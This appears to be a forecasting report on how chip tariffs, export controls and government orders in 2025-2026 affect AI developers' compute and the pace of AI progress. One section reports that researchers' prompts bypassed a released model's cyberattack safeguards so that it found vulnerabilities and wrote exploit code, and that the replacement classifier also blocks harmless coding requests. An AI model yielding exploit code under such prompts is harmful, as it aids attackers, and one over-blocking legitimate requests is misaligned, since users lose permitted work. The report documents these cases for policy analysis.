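The exemption for servers came a day after they published, and it removed Mexico's advantage. In 2025 the United States imported more servers from Taiwan than from Mexico, so Mexico's share fell below half, if the two sets of figures use similar categories. A forecast that the April tariff would shift assembly to Mexico would have been wrong about the direction. If the government ended the exemption but kept Mexico's duty-free access, the incentive would return, and companies could respond fairly quickly because several big assemblers already have Mexican plants.

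Policy deserves more of the credit for TSMC's factories in Arizona. TSMC announced the first one on 15 May 2020, the day BIS restricted its sales to Huawei, and said it was counting on federal and state support. It later enlarged the plan several times. In March 2025, weeks after Trump threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips, it added $100 billion, bringing the total to $165 billion. TSMC is unlikely to have put this much capacity in Arizona without subsidies and pressure from Washington, because most of its engineers and suppliers are in Taiwan.

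But policy explains where companies build new American factories better than it explains the factories' schedules, which depended mostly on whether the company had customers. Tariffs also work against moving factories to the United States. Patel and colleagues estimated that the April 2025 tariffs would make chip-making tools 15% more expensive for factories there, and said that companies with the most American production would lose the most.

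The Arizona factories add to world supply only if TSMC would otherwise have built less capacity in total. TSMC has kept expanding in Taiwan, so some of the Arizona capacity may be extra, paid for partly by subsidies. Some may also have replaced Taiwanese capacity that would have been ready sooner, since the first Arizona factory took more than four years from announcement to volume production. Forecasts up to 2028 can reasonably assume that these two effects roughly cancel out, and that Arizona changes how much supply would survive a crisis in Taiwan more than how much there is in a normal year. Arizona protects only partly against such a crisis until packaging moves too, because TSMC at first sent its Arizona wafers to Taiwan to be packaged.

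## Allowing for AI developers that change their plans

AI developers can change their plans faster than chipmakers can move factories. Within weeks, a developer can rent from another cloud company, train a smaller model or postpone a release. A single policy can therefore take compute away from one developer and make it cheaper for a competitor.

### Rating a developer's exposure

A forecaster should rate each developer separately for each measure. The rating depends on who makes the developer's chips, where its data centres are, who owns them, who else rents there, and whether a government can restrict the models themselves.

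A developer loses a share *p*(1 − *r*) of its compute, where *p* is the share that the measure reaches and *r* is the fraction of that share the developer can replace. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 40% of its compute in Malaysia, providers cancel contracts for half of that, and the developer replaces a quarter of the lost compute elsewhere. Then *p* is 20%, *r* is 25%, and the developer loses 15% of its compute.

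The ratings below are judgements based on each developer's suppliers and sites.

| Developer | Tariff on servers entering the US | Chip export controls | Order restricting its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Medium: rents from firms that borrow | Low, except in Abu Dhabi | High |
| Anthropic | Medium: rents, mostly from cash-rich firms | Low | High |
| Google DeepMind | Low: Google pays in cash | Low | Medium: Google has other income |
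| Alibaba and Tencent | None | High: rent abroad | Low: publish many models for download |
| DeepSeek | None | High: short of Nvidia chips | Low: publishes its models |

American developers have spread their orders among suppliers. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's chips, while OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia but has signed large contracts with AMD and Broadcom. This protects them from trouble at one supplier, such as a letter to Nvidia alone, but gives little protection from a measure that hits TSMC or the memory makers, on which all of these suppliers depend. Moving a model to a different kind of chip means rewriting software, so a second supplier counts towards *r* in the short run only if the developer already runs large models on that supplier's chips.

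AI developers that use data centres abroad also depend on US export licences. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At about 2,000 watts per chip, that first phase would run roughly 100,000 chips. If they were all Blackwells, they would provide as much compute as 250,000 H100s, which is 14% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 and a much smaller share of what it uses now.

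Washington and Abu Dhabi agreed on chip sales in principle the same month, but Commerce did not approve G42's purchases until November, and it capped them at 35,000 chips. Microsoft, which runs its own data centres in the Emirates, had received licences in September. If Commerce stopped the licences, OpenAI would lose the site, but it could still use chips in any American data centre with spare power.

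US rules have often treated American cloud companies better than foreign ones. SemiAnalysis argued in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule favoured Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and smaller cloud firms. The November 2026 remote-access rule also exempts many American buyers. A developer renting computing power abroad is therefore safer with an American hyperscaler than with a local company in the same city.

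The companies' public positions on export controls roughly track their businesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made chip controls on China more important, and the company later supported the Diffusion Rule. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, so its position also suits its interests. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that more countries should be able to buy American AI if they accepted conditions, but that China should not. Microsoft, which sells cloud services in countries the rule capped, asked the government to remove the caps. These positions help predict who will lobby for a change, but they are weak evidence of its effects.

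### The order that withdrew Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that exploited one of them. On 12 June, after officials learned of this, the Commerce Department issued its directive requiring licences for any foreign user, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

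In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders can repeat the test on publicly available models. The government published no evidence of its own.

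Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about sales to foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described it as new both to control a model and to treat online access as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The firm saw the pending remote-access bill as a sign that BIS needed new authority from Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted it within three weeks, so a forecaster should assume the department may try to use the same power again.

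On 26 June Commerce allowed some American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5. It lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and computing capacity for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

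### GPT-5.6, the voluntary framework and the Pentagon

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 shortly before its planned release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI gave a preview to around 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a general launch on 8 July.

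Both episodes followed an executive order of 2 June that set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The executive order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the order against Anthropic made it too risky for developers to refuse to take part, so the framework amounts to licensing. It also acknowledges that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

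The administration finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. Forecasters therefore cannot tell whether the 30 days come after a developer's own testing or run alongside it, so the likely delay per model ranges from nothing to a month. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based", which suggests that past decisions may be a poor guide to future ones.

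Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns customers rather than releases. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation threatens Anthropic's sales to the military and military contractors but does not take away any of its chips. OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work as Anthropic's talks broke down, so it probably gained some of the business Anthropic lost.

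### Release and development

Restrictions on a finished model delay its release, and may hardly slow the work on the next one.

| Restriction in 2026 | Who lost access | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All customers | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Approved US organisations | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's internal use | Foreign employees | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 companies | 12 days |

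The restriction on Anthropic's employees is the only one in the table that directly affected development. If 40% of its researchers were foreign nationals, and the new models made them 20% faster than the older ones they could still use, losing access would have cut those researchers' output by a sixth and the whole group's by about 7%. That is roughly one day lost over two weeks. Both inputs are illustrative, but reasonable alternatives also give a loss of a few days at most. If the order had lasted a year, the loss would have been over three weeks of research.

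Anthropic also lost little revenue from this one episode. It lasted 19 days, or 5% of a year, so even if the two models would have brought in 40% of Anthropic's revenue and no customers had switched to its older models, the company would have lost about 2% of its annual revenue. The chips that had been serving those models were free for other work during that time.

A regular 30-day review would keep the public about a month behind where it would otherwise be, however many models went through it. In the terms used for compute, this is a level shock to release dates. The review would slow development only if it also covered developers' internal use, reduced revenue enough to cut chip orders, or led developers to avoid training models to have certain abilities. Forecasters should therefore include the delay when predicting what the public can use, and mostly ignore it when predicting what laboratories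 have built.

The analysis firm RANE (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. Delays of two or three weeks are too short to have much of either effect. The greater risk is that foreign customers stop relying on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and they recommend keeping open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download these models' weights, so no government can switch off the copies. Customers who follow this advice would reduce American developers' revenue gradually, so the effect belongs in forecasts that cover several years.

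Developers can also prepare for another order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Under a similar order, a developer that could do this would lose only its foreign customers.

### Efficiency and shortage in China

Chinese developers have spent years adapting to chip shortages. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, whose links to other chips are slower than the H100's. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote low-level code to manage traffic over the slow links.

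Others have saved chips when running finished models. SemiAnalysis describes Chinese companies processing many users' requests together, which lowers the cost per answer but makes each user wait longer. The companies also use separate chips for reading a prompt and writing the answer, because the two jobs need different things from the hardware.

Many people credit US controls for this work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the best statistical evidence. It counts how often developers copied ("forked") open-source language-model projects on GitHub. Around major US policy events, forks of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, against 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compression and other ways to save compute.

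These are correlations, and the rise amounts to about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. China was promoting open-source software before the controls, and developers everywhere were trying to save on expensive compute. The study therefore supports the view that the controls influenced what Chinese researchers worked on, but it cannot show that Chinese AI is better than it would have been with more chips.

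Other evidence suggests that the shortage held developers back. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His remark is more credible because he had little to gain from telling Washington that the controls were working.

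Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 evaluation by the British and American governments in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 fully exploited none of 41 software flaws, while the best American models averaged 20. A shortage of compute could explain that gap, but so could differences in data, staff or priorities, and the evaluators used only one benchmark.

A chip shortage can make developers more efficient and still leave them with less capable models. If controls cut a developer's compute by a fraction *L* and raise its efficiency by a fraction *e* beyond what it would have achieved anyway, its effective compute changes by (1 − *L*)(1 + *e*) − 1. Offsetting a 30% cut takes an extra efficiency gain of 43%. Nobody has measured *e*. American developers can also copy whatever DeepSeek publishes, which means much of the gain doesn't narrow the gap between them. A forecast should start with a small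 *e*, perhaps 10%, and test how much the result changes at 40%.

Developers can also cope with a chip shortage by publishing their models' weights. Other companies can then run the models on their own chips, so the developer needs fewer chips to reach many users. Outsiders also improve the models. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. Publishing weights does little to help a developer train a larger model, which still needs thousands of linked chips.

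### Renting abroad and the November 2026 rule

Chinese developers found many of those chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services, which was legal at the time. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. Introl, an infrastructure company, gives two examples in its post *Remote Access Security Act*: INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwells through the Japanese company Datasection. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence starting at about 300 Blackwells, far fewer than in either deal.

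Chip sellers went further than the rule required. Nvidia had already said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told cloud firms they would not supply any firm that rented capacity to Chinese tenants. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A forecaster who estimated *p* from the rule's threshold alone would have set it too low.

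Banks reacted just as quickly. According to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), they now want borrowers to prove they hold US licences before drawing on loans to buy chips. This affects part of a $48 billion lending boom in Southeast Asia. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, summarises a Bloomberg report of 25 November on four delayed loans together worth $7.8 billion. By then nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

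SemiAnalysis counts a larger total, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of *No Red Flags*. Adding this to Bloomberg's figure would be a mistake, because a frozen loan and a frozen rental contract may belong to the same project. The SemiAnalysis total also combines cancellations with delays, which licences could end.

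At the price per chip in Tencent's contracts, $12.58 billion would rent about 157,000 Blackwells, or 390,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a fifth of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. This amount is best treated as a rough upper limit on what Chinese developers have lost so far, because some projects will get licences and some tenants will rent compute elsewhere.

The chips are going to other users. Stan reports that sellers have offered thousands of Nvidia's B300s for resale, that B300 rents have fallen about 7% in a month, and that Asian data centres are seeking American customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported on 30 November that in the United States, Anthropic had returned some rented chips and SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by nearly 30%. Parekh expects the rule to free more capacity for American developers. If rents keep falling into 2027, the forecaster should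 also put less weight on the assumption that other buyers will take every chip China cannot.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This makes technical sense because answering one user's request takes at most a few linked chips, so a developer could spread the work over many sites that are each below the threshold. But sellers who refuse all Chinese tenants would block small rentals too.

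Data centres inside the United States offer another way around the rule. Garcia Herrero reads the rule as covering data centres anywhere. Nanos and colleagues, however, wrote on 4 December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in America and use them from China. The rule controls exports and transfers of chips, which favours the second reading for chips that never leave the United States. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60%. This is an estimate of what is possible, since nobody has published the actual rentals. Until Congress or BIS closes this route, a forecaster should give Chinese developers a higher *r* than the Southeast Asian losses suggest.

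### What company statements can prove

Company statements are good evidence of what a company did and when, but weaker evidence of why something happened or how much it mattered. Anthropic's posts show when its models went offline, and OpenAI's show that it limited a launch it had planned to open to everyone. But Anthropic's return of rented chips could mean that it has more than it needs, that it found a cheaper supplier, or that its own chips arrived.

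DeepSeek's reported cost of about $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Using it as the cost of matching American models would greatly overstate *e*.

Announcements of future capacity often give a maximum, such as "up to" a number of chips or gigawatts, and the buyer may never take all of it. Quarterly accounts are more reliable because executives face legal liability for false figures. Executives face less risk in interviews, where they round figures up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the United States has 100 times more compute than anywhere else, but Epoch AI's estimates by location put the American total at about seven times China's.

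## Converting a change in compute into a change in the pace of AI

To use an estimate of lost chips in an AI forecast, forecasters need to convert it into time. Simple arithmetic gives the number of days the loss sets compute back, but estimating how far AI capabilities then fall behind requires a theory of what drives AI progress, which researchers disagree about.

### How far behind schedule compute falls

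If compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, a policy that removes a fraction *x* of it puts it ln(1/(1 − *x*))/ln *g* years behind schedule. At 3.3-fold growth, a 20% cut in one year's deliveries leaves the stock of compute 14% short, which is a delay of about 46 days. At 2.5-fold growth, which is closer to Epoch AI's recent figures, the same cut in deliveries causes a 51-day delay. If factories then deliver everything they had planned for the following year, the 46-day delay shrinks to 13 days.

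The formula also works for a single country. In the scenario where China loses 115,000 H200s, it ends up about 6% short of its end-2025 compute. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the loss sets it back a little over three weeks.

A growth shock needs a different calculation. When growth falls permanently from 3.3-fold to 2.7-fold a year, the logarithmic growth rate drops by about 17%, because ln 2.7 is 83% of ln 3.3. Comparing the annual gains of 230% and 170% would give a misleading 26%. Compute falls about 61 days further behind schedule each year, so it is 184 days behind after three years. The delay matches that from the one-time loss after nine months and is four times as long after three years.

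Blocking a batch of chips usually causes a level shock. Barring a country from each new generation of chips is closer to a growth shock, because much of the growth in compute comes from better chips.

### A model that ties progress to compute

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a link between the time horizon and compute.

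They started with two equations. In the first, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms *A*, so *Y* = *F*(*AC*). Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore helps as much as doubling the compute. The second equation describes research, where *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. If experimental compute *E* grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value within months, because any burst of progress raises *A* and makes the next idea harder to find. The ratio can stay constant only if *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*.

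Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when *AC* rises by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is γ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, this becomes:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. They estimated γ at about 0.45 and used a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.9.

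A 46-day delay in compute would eventually delay the horizon by 46 days. The delay in the horizon would be smaller at first, because a developer keeps the algorithms it already has.

### How well the evidence supports the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

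The researchers fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, and it explained 90.6% of the variation within each group (the shared-slope R-squared). The horizon rose less than expected for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 94.9%. At the estimated slope, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

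This is decent evidence for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two families. It does not test the second equation, in which experimental compute alone drives research. The steady trends of 2019 to 2025 do not test it either, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates look proportional, and OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the second equation, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

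The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. With this slowdown, AI can do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the progress toward it happens during the slowdown. If returns to compute diminish, as evidence from the largest models hints, the delays would grow, and one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

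### METR's faster trend

When the researchers fitted their model, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The earlier rows in the table come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

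| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 110 days | 10-fold |

Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings away, so models would reach it around September 2027 at the current pace. That is about two years earlier than the Whitfill forecast that assumes no slowdown. It is also before 2028, when OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow, so that slowdown would no longer affect this milestone.

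The faster trend is probably not an artefact of how METR estimates task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the estimated date of the one-month milestone by more than four months in either direction, which is more than most policy shocks would.

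Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also harder in some ranges than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the later acceleration came where progress should have been harder. The finding is also a reason to doubt that γ is constant, because the same increase in compute would multiply the horizon by different factors in different ranges.

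A larger concern is that METR's time horizons may not reflect ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the gap was widening. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast should therefore state whether it covers checkable software tasks or AI's usefulness at work, since the two are progressing at different speeds.

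### Whether compute growth explains the faster trend

If the Whitfill model still held with the same multiplier, compute growth would have had to rise from about 3.3-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates instead fell to about 2.5-fold. Its index for running AI agents, which also counts memory, grew 4.6-fold, less than half the required rate.

The leading developers have gained compute faster than the world as a whole, and they can devote a larger share of it to training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could let them keep increasing training compute five-fold a year for another year or two. If all their research compute grew that fast, the horizon would double every 5.2 months, which would account for less than two-fifths of the change. But training compute had already been growing four- to five-fold a year before 2025.

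Compute growth explains little of the acceleration, even if compute bought in the rush of 2023 affected models with a lag. With such a lag, the weaker compute growth since 2024 should have slowed progress in 2026, but progress sped up. Two other explanations fit better.

AI now does much of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

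Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of this assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could show a one-time jump with no lasting change in pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

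The other explanation is that developers found a more efficient way to improve models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning would speed up progress without more chips or AI researchers, but the gain could fade once it takes up a large share of training compute, because the compute spent on it could then grow only as fast as total training compute.

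Anthropic's safety policy also makes this distinction, with a threshold for progress that doubles in speed because of AI rather than because of more compute or other inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

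### How much of a compute loss still reaches AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues excluded a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, and wrote that their model would stop being accurate if one began. AI progress already no longer follows the relationship they estimated, but that doesn't mean compute has stopped mattering.

If compute and AI researchers contribute separately, compute growth still accounts for the horizon's old pace of doubling every seven months, which is about half the current pace. A 17% fall in compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 9%. If AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, they make each chip more productive but cannot replace it, so the horizon's growth would slow by the full 17%.

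Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent speed-up rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which extra research labour hardly helps without extra compute. The pace of progress roughly doubled even though labour grew faster and compute did not. But Davidson thinks that a compute bottleneck could appear later, and that some algorithms may only emerge at larger training scales, so it is sensible to calculate the pace both with and without a bottleneck.

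The table shows how long after November 2026 public models take to reach two horizons, starting from a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. The one-time loss is the 46-day delay from a 20% cut in deliveries, and the lasting slowdown is the 17% fall in compute growth. For simplicity, both start at once.

| Case | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 9.5 months | 22.4 months |
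| One-time loss, half passes through | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| One-time loss, all passes through | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Lasting slowdown, half passes through | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Lasting slowdown, all passes through | +1.9 | +4.5 |

Even a severe policy shock therefore moves the one-month milestone by less than two months. If the doubling time were 5 months instead of 3.6, that milestone would come 3.7 months later even without a shock. In a forecast of a year or less, uncertainty about the trend is larger than the effect of most chip policies.

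### Research that needs few chips

The share that passes through could also be lower than half, because some important ideas took little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 algorithmic improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on a single machine with eight chips that together had less than a tenth of one H100's capacity.

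Barnett's evidence supports the claim that many past algorithmic discoveries would have been possible under a cap on the size of experiments. This is weaker than Barnett's conclusion that US export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because a chip shortage reduces how many experiments researchers can run, at every size. The study also counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea still works in larger models. It excludes reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of the leading American developers.

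The compute used to develop each improvement has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. If the trend continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. That is a small number for a large developer, but a smaller Chinese company or university might struggle to rent that many under the November 2026 rule. Barnett's results are therefore a reason to reduce the pass-through for large Chinese developers somewhat, but not to zero.

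### Moving compute from customers to research

Developers can protect research by serving fewer customers. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its compute for research and 40% to run models for customers. If it loses 14% of its total compute, it can keep the same amount for research by cutting the compute that serves customers by about a third. It could instead take the whole loss from experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assumed in one calculation that training runs use about a tenth of research compute. Under that assumption, the developer could protect every training run by cutting its other experiments by about a quarter.

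These choices work better against a one-time loss than against a lasting slowdown. Raising the research share from 60% to 80% gives a one-time increase of a third in research compute. That would offset a fall from 3.3-fold to 2.7-fold annual growth for about 17 months, after which research compute would grow as slowly as the total. Serving fewer customers also brings in less money for the next purchase of chips, so the slowdown could get worse. A forecaster should therefore expect a growth shock to appear first in prices, usage limits and revenue, and only later in research.

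### Why compute growth may slow without any policy

Forecasters also need to know how fast compute would have grown without the policy. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unsure of the returns, so they raise spending in steps and wait to see how each one turns out before committing to the next.

Epoch's best guess was that each ten-fold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The delay is five years, rather than the roughly two years from adding one year per ten-fold increase, because delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

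The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch puts the increase at eight months for each ten-fold rise and calls four months plausible. Companies can also start on permits before they have the money, and a few, like xAI, build much faster than most. Investors may be less cautious than Epoch assumed, now that annual AI spending is approaching $1 trillion. Growth in new capacity has slowed since 2023, as Epoch's argument implies, but the end of the 2023 rush and the shortage of memory would also explain the slowdown.

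Under this argument, a policy that delays every project does more harm than one that delays a single project. Suppose a developer increases its compute ten-fold every three years, or 2.15-fold a year. A tariff or permit rule that adds two months to each three-year round would lower that to 2.07-fold a year, a growth shock that cuts the growth rate by about 5%. A single two-month delay would be a level shock, which sets the developer back two months but leaves its growth rate unchanged.

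### Why a six-week training delay may cost only days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and will last at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

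The 20% cut in deliveries also sets compute back by about six weeks, yet it delays AI progress by 24 to 46 days. The main difference is that Anthropic keeps all its chips, so its researchers can use them for experiments, smaller models and reinforcement learning while the large run waits. A company that loses chips has to give up some of this work. Anthropic's run will also benefit from six more weeks of algorithmic progress, and if the company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have about 11% more by then.

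The AI Futures Project's model also gives AI a large role in doing research, so a company's existing AI keeps advancing research while its next AI is delayed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would automate coding. They now prefer measures of how much AI speeds up engineers, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation.

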